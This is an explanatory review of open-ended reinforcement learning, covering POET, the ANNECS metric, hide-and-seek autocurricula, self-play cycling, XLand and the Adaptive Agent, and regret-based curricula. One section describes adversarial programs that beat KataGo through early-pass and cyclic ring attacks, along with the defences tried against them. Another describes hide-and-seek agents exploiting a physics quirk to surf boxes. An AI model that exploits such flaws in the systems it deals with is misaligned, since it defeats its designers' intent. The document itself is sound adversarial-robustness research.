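Each number also had a maximum. The upper limit on stump height started at 0.4 and changed by 0.2 at a time, so it reached its maximum of 5 after 23 increases. The upper limit on gap width also reached its maximum after 23 increases. These rules allow at most about 123,000 combinations of gap and stump ranges, and most of them barely differ from their neighbours.

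Wang and colleagues recognised that POET could eventually "max out" the difficulty. They also pointed out that the walker's fixed body limits how wide a gap it can jump, however well it learns. The 2025 survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* describes a later extension of POET that evolves the body together with the controller and the course.

### Courses drawn by a network

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-picked numbers with a second small neural network that generates the terrain. The network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks are so simple that they produce only flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add units and connections, and the terrain becomes more intricate. In principle, a large enough network of this kind can produce any landscape.

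This created a problem for the novelty ranking, because two quite different networks can draw almost the same hill. Their internal numbers are therefore a poor measure of how much the courses differ. Wang and colleagues instead ordered the walkers by how well they did on each course, and counted a course as novel if its order differed from those of other courses.

POET runs every current and archived walker on the new course. It raises very low scores to a fixed floor and lowers very high ones to a fixed ceiling, so that differences between two very poor or two excellent attempts don't count. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best. The difference between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

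Suppose there are three walkers: a sprinter, a plodder and a high-stepper that walks with one leg raised.

| Course | Sprinter | Plodder | High-stepper | Ranks | Distance from flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 260 | 220 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| Long slope | 240 | 200 | 150 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| Low bumps | 180 | 210 | 140 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 |
| High stumps | 60 | 110 | 230 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.41 |

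The slope is harder than flat ground for all three walkers, but their ranking stays the same, so the slope has no novelty. The high-stepper's gait wastes energy on flat ground but suits the stumps, where the ranking is reversed. The distance between the flat-ground and stump rankings is therefore √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, the largest possible with three walkers.

Because this measure uses only scores, researchers could apply it to almost any kind of task. But on the old five-number courses, POET needed 82 per cent more training with it to match the variety and difficulty it had reached with the hand-made measure. It also depends on having many walkers. Three walkers have only six possible rankings, ignoring ties, so the measure can keep finding differences only because the archive keeps growing.

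Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier comparisons on the new terrain. From each of five runs, they picked one early, one middle and one late course, choosing the one with the lowest initial score at each stage. They then trained new walkers either directly on the course or on a flattened copy that slowly rose to full height. These walkers solved some of the early courses. Direct training solved none of the late ones, and walkers trained on the rising terrain did significantly worse than POET on them. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) cites a similar finding from another group that, in difficult environments, agents that evolved together with their environments were more robust and general than agents that evolved directly.

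### The ANNECS curves

To compare the old and new versions, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
- Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

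Each version ran five times for 60,000 iterations. One run of the new version, with 40 active courses, took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two curves rose at a similar rate at first. The old version's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while the new version's kept rising in an almost straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000.

The old version behaved as expected, given its five numbers. But the comparison changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule along with the encoding, so the curves alone can't show how much the encoding contributed. In separate tests on the old courses, neither the new novelty measure nor the new transfer rule produced more varied or more difficult courses, so the encoding is the most likely cause of the difference.

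Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown in the new version to the growing difficulty of the courses. Walkers need more training before they score 200, so each course takes longer to produce new ones. The curve could therefore slow even without a shortage of new terrain. The researchers still expect the new curve to flatten eventually, because a world made only of obstacle courses has a limited number of challenges that this walker could physically overcome.

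### Networks that can grow

Even with unlimited terrain, a walker whose network never grows may reach the limit of what it can learn. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, tested this by letting the walkers' networks grow too. Each network starts with its inputs wired directly to the motors and gains units and connections by mutation. They compared this version with Enhanced POET using its usual network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, and a smaller one with two layers of 20.

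The small network did much worse, solving fewer than 80 courses in a whole run. The usual network kept up with the growing ones at first, but its ANNECS curve began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. The curve for the best version with growing networks kept rising steadily. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks eventually lack the capacity for harder courses, and that a bigger fixed network would only delay this.

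The comparison between the two fixed networks supports the idea that the usual network slowed down because it had too few units, since the two differ only in size. The evidence from the growing networks is harder to interpret. For most of the run, the most successful version had fewer units than the others. If it solved more courses with a smaller network, a shortage of units can't fully explain the slowdown.

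Nasir and colleagues had also changed the training method, because evolution strategies can't add units to a network. The new method tested far more candidate walkers per iteration, and a run took about three times as long. Growing networks did poorly with no transfer or random transfer. They did best when walkers moved only between courses whose best networks had a similar structure, and each newcomer replaced only part of the resident population. With only two runs of each version, the experiment makes agent capacity a plausible second limit on POET, but it doesn't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of how the agents learn.

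### What ANNECS leaves out

ANNECS is a running total, so it can't fall, even if the walkers lose every skill they have learned. If a system solved 1,000 new courses in its first 1,000 iterations and only one in every 1,000 after that, its ANNECS would keep rising, so the slope is more informative than the total.

The ANNECS curve can flatten because the agents find every new course too easy or because the remaining courses are too hard for them to learn. Wang and colleagues blamed the old version's plateau on a lack of new courses, while Nasir and colleagues blamed their slowdown on the agents. The curve looks the same in both cases, so researchers need to examine which courses POET is rejecting to find the cause.

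The count also depends on the agents in the run. If training produced a walker that scored above 300 on any terrain its body could cross, every new course would be either too easy or impossible, and ANNECS would stop rising once the walkers were as capable as they could be. A population of narrow walkers could reach a higher ANNECS, because many courses would remain difficult for all of them.

This also complicates comparisons between training methods, since each run uses its own walkers to judge new courses. Nasir and colleagues therefore tested each method's walkers on 60 recent courses from the other methods. The best version with growing networks left 10 per cent of them unsolved, fewer than any other. This result is more persuasive than the version's higher ANNECS, though each comes from only two runs.

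ANNECS doesn't measure difficulty, because every course adds one to the count, whether it is a gentle slope or a field of boulders. It doesn't measure generality either. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the example of an agent that only ever sees mazes. If it struggles with each new maze before solving it, the count keeps going up while the agent gains no ability outside mazes.

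Neither condition directly tests whether an environment is novel, despite the metric's name. POET selects for novelty in a separate step, so a system without that step could achieve a high ANNECS with many near-duplicates, as long as its agents had to relearn each one. For this reason, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) adds a third condition, that the task must be interesting.

### Many specialists

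POET's walkers are mostly specialists. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run of Enhanced POET created and solved, and tested each course's walker on all the others. The early walkers mostly failed on later courses, but later walkers also had limited success on earlier ones, and none could solve most of the 80. Each walker trains on one course at a time, so its training doesn't reward it for keeping skills that its current course doesn't need.

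*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes ACCEL, which trains a single walker on many courses chosen by regret, roughly the gap between the walker's score and the best score possible. ACCEL also eventually generated courses that met all three difficulty thresholds when it used POET's original five-number encoding. Its walker solved 12 per cent of a varied set of such courses it had not trained on, compared with 1 and 2 per cent for two rival methods. In a related experiment that encoded courses with eight numbers, ACCEL used less than 0.5 per cent as many simulation steps as POET.

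On six of the hardest courses that POET had solved, ACCEL's walkers rarely succeeded. The comparison was uneven because a POET walker always faced the same arrangement of obstacles, while ACCEL's walkers faced a new one on each attempt. POET may therefore reach harder individual courses but produce walkers that can do little else. Although POET needs transfer to reach very difficult courses, ACCEL's results show that a system can generate such courses, and learn to solve some of them, without a population of walkers that trade places.

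### How far POET is open-ended

Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer who tries to predict the features of its courses or the skills of its walkers. Mutation keeps producing courses that the observer didn't foresee, but each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it will look like. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its walkers can solve every possible course.

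That is best read as the latest point at which POET could stop. "Every possible terrain" has to mean every terrain the walker's body can cross, because the network that draws the terrain can also draw an impassable cliff. POET could stop much earlier if its walkers can't learn the remaining terrain, as Nasir and colleagues' results with a small network suggest. Later systems have mostly tried to widen the range of environments. For example, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a version of POET in which a language model writes the environments.

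Hughes and colleagues base their argument on how POET works and don't measure any observer's predictions. Their argument is also a little too easy to satisfy, because the random walk met their definition by making small, unpredictable changes to what came before. Wang and colleagues anticipated a similar complaint, that POET might do little more than wander through the space of possible problems. They replied that its walkers learn real skills, such as crossing very rough ground and bracing for a landing after a long fall. The runs without transfer support this reply, because POET solved courses that met all three thresholds only when its walkers could build on skills learned on other courses.

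## Hide-and-seek and self-play

A course in POET stays the same while a walker learns to cross it, so the system has to keep supplying new courses. In a competitive game, an opponent that is also learning can supply the new problems, which creates an autocurriculum.

Leibo and colleagues call one result of training against a learning opponent "exploration by exploitation". A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to give up some reward to try actions that may turn out worse. Against a learning opponent, the agent can always do whatever brings the most reward at the moment and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the best action changes as the opponent learns.

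### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and a random layout of walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

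A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders score 1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers score the opposite. The only other scoring rule is a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents get no reward for touching a box.

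| Phase | Team | What it learns | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | To chase and run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders | To build a fort from locked boxes | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | To jump into the fort from a ramp | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | To lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | To ride a box to the fort | about 380 million |
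| 6 | Hiders | To lock all the boxes before building | after phase 5 |

In phase 5, the seekers bring a box to one of the locked ramps, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" it to the fort. This works because of a quirk in the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't on the ground. If the agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too.

Baker and colleagues had expected phase 4 to be the last. About 270 million episodes passed between phase 4 and box surfing, more than twice as many as all the earlier phases combined. If they had stopped at 300 million episodes, they could reasonably have reported that the autocurriculum had levelled off after four phases.

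"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" reports no seventh phase. It describes the range of strategies in this world as limited and unlikely to extend beyond these six. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, and teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all. The hiders therefore still had reason to look for a better strategy, but competition can't produce one that the world doesn't allow.

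Reward is a poor measure of progress here because neither team's score changes if both improve equally. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures work for strategies that use boxes and ramps, but they could easily miss one that uses neither.

### What more computation changed

The standard set-up updated the agents' networks using batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. In the experiments on scale, it took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach phase 4. Halving the batch size to 32,000 made training take longer but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000, training never converged.

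Scale therefore mattered greatly below a threshold. But these experiments measured only how quickly agents reached phase 4. They don't show that a larger batch would produce a seventh phase, and Baker and colleagues attribute the end of the sequence to the limited world.

Fewer phases also appeared when the layouts were less random, and hiders sometimes learned simpler strategies, such as running away with a box as a shield.

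Baker and colleagues also compared competition with a form of artificial curiosity, in which an agent earns rewards for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Agents trained this way moved boxes most when "situation" meant only the boxes' positions on the floor. They moved the boxes much less when it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. The researchers had to choose which kind of novelty to reward to get interesting behaviour, whereas hide-and-seek needed no such choice.

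### How much carried over to other tasks

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had trained on curiosity alone.

| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | slightly better than both |
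| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Object Counting | Predict how many hidden boxes went left and right | slightly worse than curiosity |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as no earlier training, but slower to learn |

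The last result is the most surprising, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. All five tests used the same kinds of object and the same actions as the game, so they were a fairly easy test of generality. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognising objects, but that their skills were too closely tied to the game to use separately.

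They also tested agents from each phase. Memory, as measured by the navigation tasks, improved during training. Performance on the building tasks was unrelated to how far the hiders had progressed at hide-and-seek, from forts to ramp defence to surf defence.

The hiders learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could move, but they learned this over about ten million episodes against seekers that used ramps. The behavior may therefore not be planning around an opponent, though it looks like it. The transfer tests contain no opponents, so they can't show whether an agent could work out a response to an unfamiliar attack during a single game.

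### How self-play can go round in circles

Baker and colleagues trained their agents by *self-play*, in which a program's opponents are copies of itself. The opponent is always about the right strength, and it improves when the program does. But beating the latest copy is a sign of progress only if the game is *transitive*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if, whenever strategy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

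Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so a program that trains only against its latest version keeps cycling through the same three strategies. Each version always beats the one before it, so a graph of wins against the previous version would show perfect progress. Yet against all three strategies, each version wins once, loses once and draws once. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls a game *cyclic* if every strategy's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses to others. In such a game, a program can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall.

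Forgetting can cause the same problem in games with more room for skill. Leibo and colleagues point out that if a program loses its defence against an old strategy because its opponents have stopped using that strategy, the strategy can return and succeed again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of their earlier versions as well as the latest one.

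The effect of this is easy to calculate for rock-paper-scissors if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the program faces each earlier version equally often.

| Earlier versions | Average for rock | Average for paper | Average for scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rock, paper | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the pool contains rock and paper, the program no longer switches to scissors, because paper still does best against the two together. Over a long run, the pool approaches equal shares of all three strategies, where no choice has an advantage against the mixture. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The pool stops the program from cycling through the same strategies, but it also ends learning, because the game has no better strategy left to find.

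AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate pool called a league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes it as a growing number of diverse agents that train against one another. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) explains why a league can work. It divides a game's strategies into layers by skill, with the rock-paper-scissors cycles inside each layer. A population that covers the cycles in its layer can move up to the next, and it needs less variety as it gets stronger.

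If that picture held for Go, cycles should hardly affect a program far stronger than the best humans, so it should not lose to a player that amateurs can beat.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

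In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. (This is a different team from the one that built POET.) The adversary started from a random network and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, and it first played older, weaker versions that searched less. Its training used less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

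Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the computer rules for ending a game. It got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games against a version that did no search. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained another adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. This *cyclic attack*, named after the shape of the ring, won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo without search. It won 95.7 per cent at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, gives a win rate of 97.3 per cent against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million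 visits, the attack won 72 per cent of games against the unpatched version.

The adversary is a poor Go player: it loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. A superhuman program is therefore part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Human experts can also learn the attack and use it without a computer's help against several other superhuman programs. In concurrent work, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero did no search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits.

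In ordinary play, though, KataGo is far stronger than people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), most people in the Go world had not expected him to win even with that advantage. A program this strong can still make mistakes that an amateur wouldn't.

### Attempts to close the hole

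Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Visits by the defender | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

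KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions that people had set up to contain dangerous rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack but not against new versions of it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that more search helped the December network, whose loss rate fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits.

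Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December network at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search.

The nine rounds of attack and defence were a deliberate autocurriculum. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat every adversary so far, and the new adversaries could beat earlier defenders. By the usual test for cycling, both sides were progressing rather than going in circles.

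But the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender. A newly trained adversary, not involved in the nine rounds, used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, though only 4 per cent at 4,096. Both adversaries used rings that, to a person, differ only subtly from the earlier ones and can be defended against in almost the same way. The defender seems to have learned to counter particular kinds of ring without learning the danger common to all of them.

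Cycling and poor coverage are therefore separate problems. The arms race didn't return to old strategies, but it covered only a small part of what an opponent could do. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many the defender could practise against.

The third defence tested whether KataGo was vulnerable because its network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top professionals, but a version of the cyclic attack beat it in 78 per cent of games.

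They argue that self-play itself is therefore a likely cause. An opponent that judges rings the same way as the program won't set out to exploit the mistake, so training may never correct it. This is plausible but unproven, since deep learning more generally could also be responsible. A direct test would be to train a Go program against a varied league of opponents and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggested methods of this kind but didn't try them.

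Their attacks predate KataGo's latest networks. Training is still going, and KataGo's website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. KataGo rates its networks through games against a variety of opponents "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of those opponents are KataGo networks. A higher rating therefore can't show whether an outside attacker could still win with a ring.

### Training with unfamiliar teammates

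Training for cooperation can also cover too narrow a range of partners, so an agent that works well with copies of itself may fail with a partner that acts differently. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) turns the search for difficult partners into an autocurriculum. It alternates between training a new teammate that exposes the agent's weaknesses and training the agent to work with all the teammates so far.

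It chooses teammates by *cooperative regret*, the score a teammate could achieve with its ideal partner minus the score it achieves with the agent. If a cook could earn 100 points with its ideal partner but earns 40 with the agent, the regret is 60. High regret shows that better teamwork is possible. A cook that scores badly with every partner has little regret, and the agent can learn little from playing with it.

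Maximising regret alone can favour a teammate that cooperates perfectly while its partner does exactly what the ideal partner would do, but sabotages the task after any deviation. Regret would be high, but the agent could learn nothing useful once it had deviated. ROTATE therefore also measures regret from situations that arise mid-game, including those that only the agent gets into, and rewards the teammate if a good partner could still succeed with it from there.

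Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game where either player can end the game with a "sabotage" move. Teammates trained on ordinary regret were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the possible situations, while those trained with ROTATE hardly ever chose it.

The main tests used six cooperative tasks: a foraging game and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In each task, the agent played with 9 to 13 capable teammates it had never trained with. ROTATE had a higher average score than all six other methods on five of the tasks, although one of those methods did about equally well in two kitchens. The exception was a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, so cooperation matters less.

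In one kitchen, the agent did best with new partners after training with teammates of intermediate helpfulness. But in the foraging game, training with more helpful teammates produced better agents throughout the range tested.

Wang and colleagues describe ROTATE as open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, with the teammates as artifacts and the agent as the observer. The design fits the definition well, because each new teammate is hard for the current agent but possible to learn from. However, scores with new partners at the end of training don't measure whether the series of teammates stays novel and learnable in the definition's sense.

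They do test a kind of generality that the Go programs lacked. The agent has to infer what sort of partner it has from the partner's behaviour and adjust during the game, which is closer to strategic behaviour than a fixed reply learned over millions of episodes. But each agent is trained and tested in the same kitchen or foraging game, so the results show that it can deal with new partners there, not whether it could do a different job.

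## XLand and the Adaptive Agent

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train separately for each one (Google DeepMind, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, 2021). DeepMind built XLand to train one agent for many games. XLand generates simple 3D worlds and the games that agents play in them. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on about 700,000 of these games and tested it on games it had not played before.

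### How XLand makes a task

Each XLand task combines a world, a game and other players. The world is a landscape of tiles at different heights, joined by ramps and scattered with coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives every player a goal made from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". Hide-and-seek, for example, needs only "see" and its opposite. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns a point for each step at which its goal is true. The agent sees the world from its player's first-person view and knows its own goal, but not the other players' goals.

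A world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. These counts are a poor guide to variety, because a game counts as new even if the only change is from a purple sphere to a yellow one.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so XLand filters them. The agent and a player that acts at random each play every proposed task ten times. The agent trains on the task only if the random player does badly and the agent reliably beats it but seldom scores highly. The filter does much the same job as POET's minimal criterion, except that its thresholds can change. Several agents train side by side with different thresholds, and copies of the better ones replace the worse ones, with their thresholds slightly altered.

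Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in this way. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents and teammates. The first two generations earned rewards for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which encouraged them to explore.

### What five generations achieved

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different kinds of co-player. The best possible score varies greatly between tasks, so Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score by the score of the best mixture of agents they had already trained. An agent that beats this mixture therefore scores above 100 per cent.

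| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The middle row means that the final agent reached at least 82 per cent of the reference score on about nine games in ten. The tasks on which it earned no reward, such as making an opponent pick something up, were impossible for people too. Earning *some* reward is a low bar, though, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

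The agent also improved at games it never practised. Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the fifth generation and had them play hide-and-seek against one another. Later snapshots were generally better at both hiding and seeking, with little sign of the cycling that is a common problem in self-play.

The agent's strategy had clear limits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for the yellow one. The agent learned to steal the yellow sphere but never deliberately picked up the purple sphere, which would have beaten yellow.

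Stooke and colleagues also kept training the fourth generation to see whether more training would do as well as a fresh start. The fifth generation overtook it. The comparison is imperfect because the fifth generation had an extra co-player to learn from, but it suggests that an agent's own training history can hold it back, even when it has plenty of tasks left.

### Learning during the test

The Adaptive Agent, AdA, had to learn during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For example, a rule might replace two objects with a third when they touch. AdA tries the same task several times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Its network stays fixed during the test, so any improvement from one trial to the next has to come from what it remembers.

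In one task, AdA must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Combining one pair of objects produces the cube, while combining another pair destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tries combinations until one works, then spends the later trials doing it faster.

The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

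AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's, especially over the first few trials. The people's scores may be too low because some of them reported lag. "Human timescale" describes only the test, because AdA had four centuries of training beforehand.

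In one exception, people could use one object to push another that they weren't allowed to touch, and AdA couldn't. XLand almost never generates tasks that need this kind of tool use. In another exception, AdA solved a fiddly assembly task that the people couldn't, probably because it required such precise control.

AdA also didn't seem to plan its exploration. It was told how many trials remained, yet its score on the first trial was the same whether it had one trial or eight. A player with eight trials could use the first to experiment, even if that lowered its score on that trial. Bauer and colleagues note that this may not help in XLand, or that their training may have discouraged it by rewarding every trial.

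### Bigger networks, longer memories and more tasks

AdA's memory is a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Bauer and colleagues varied its size, how much of the past it could use, and the tasks AdA trained on.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Transformer | 6 to 265 million parameters | higher scores, especially with many trials |
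| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | higher scores |
| Number of tasks in the pool | 200 million or 25 billion | higher scores with more tasks, and a larger gain for the larger network |
| Variety of worlds | one empty room or 4,000 worlds | in the room, scores fell above 42 million parameters; with 4,000 worlds they rose up to at least 75 million |

The last row is the most relevant to plateaus. Bauer and colleagues gave the empty room 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects, so the two pools had about the same number of tasks. A larger network still stopped helping much sooner in the room. (The agents had also learned from different teachers, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference.)

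The gains from size look smaller once we account for computation. These comparisons gave every network the same number of training steps, but each step takes more computation in a larger network. With a fixed amount of computation, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a network of about 57 million parameters did best. When Bauer and colleagues counted only the computation for updating the network, and not for playing, larger networks still did better.

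The largest network also needed a teacher. It did much worse than a network with 23 million parameters when trained from scratch, but it did better after imitating that smaller network for its first 4 billion steps.

Even a student the same size as its teacher gained from this. Bauer and colleagues trained a 23-million-parameter agent for 25 billion steps, then started an identical network that began by imitating it. The student ended up well ahead of the teacher, even when they added the teacher's experience to the student's total. They suspect that networks develop bad habits early in training that are hard to undo. This is a cleaner version of the fourth-generation test, and it supports the same conclusion. But a third generation added less than the second had, so fresh starts don't seem to offer endless improvement.

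### Why high regret gives a curriculum

AdA's main method for choosing tasks comes from *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program selects or creates training tasks without using information about the final tests. Like ACCEL and ROTATE, many of these methods choose tasks with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's. Regret is 0 both on tasks the agent has mastered and on impossible ones. Choosing tasks with high regret therefore favors those the agent could learn but hasn't, and avoids the impossible tasks that a program choosing by low scores would keep selecting.

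In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score on a task, so PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), estimates it with a second agent. Regret is then the second agent's highest score on the task minus the first agent's average, and an adversary learns to create tasks that make this difference large.

The estimate helps explain why the tasks start easy. True regret doesn't favour easy tasks, since an agent that scores 0 on both a simple maze and a very hard one has the same regret on both. But if the second agent can't solve the hard maze either, the estimated regret is 0, and the adversary has to offer a simpler one. As both agents improve, harder mazes become solvable.

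AdA used a different method, prioritised level replay, which keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. One time in five, AdA trained on a task from the archive. The rest of the time it tried a new random task, which entered the archive if its estimated regret was higher than the lowest in the archive. The tasks grew more complex as training went on, although the method did not explicitly select for complexity.

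The estimate of regret here is the size of AdA's errors in predicting its own future reward from one moment to the next. It takes little computation but is rough. Bauer and colleagues point out that these errors tend to grow as an agent earns more reward, so a large error may not mean that there is much left to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that the method can replay only tasks that random sampling has already found. A variant avoids this limitation by making small random edits to the tasks in its archive.

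### How regret can stall learning

Training can't remove all regret. Suppose there are only two tasks, a maze and a pair of identical closed doors. The maze is worth up to 1, and the agent could learn to solve it perfectly. One of the doors hides a prize worth 1, and the agent has no way to tell which. It wins half the time, but someone who knew where the prize was would always win, so the agent's regret on this task stays at 0.5.

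| Stage | Score on maze | Regret on maze | Regret on doors | Task chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | maze |
| Later | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | maze |
| Later still | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | doors |
| From then on | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | doors |

Once regret on the maze drops below 0.5, the agent spends all its time guessing doors, so its average score over the two tasks stays at about 0.53. An agent that picked tasks by tossing a coin would learn more slowly at first but would eventually master the maze and average 0.75.

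Even so, the stalled agent's largest regret, 0.5, is as low as any agent could achieve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that learning can stop early in this way in practice, even though the agent could still improve on other tasks. They propose a stricter goal that keeps the limit on the largest regret but also requires the agent to do well on the other tasks. With their algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent kept learning where the ordinary method had stagnated.

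The rules hidden from AdA could cause the same trouble, because even an ideal player has to guess them on the first trial. Bauer and colleagues partly avoided this by estimating regret only from the last trial, after AdA had a chance to experiment.

### Do these curricula beat random tasks?

When Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter from a later-generation agent in XLand, its 10th-percentile score fell by about 65 per cent. An agent with neither the filter nor the special exploration reward learned nothing useful early in training.

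Bauer and colleagues compared random choice of training tasks with a similar filter and with prioritised replay. The filter and replay both clearly beat random choice, reaching the same score with fewer training steps and less computation. Replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. The researchers ran each version only once, though they say results varied little between runs.

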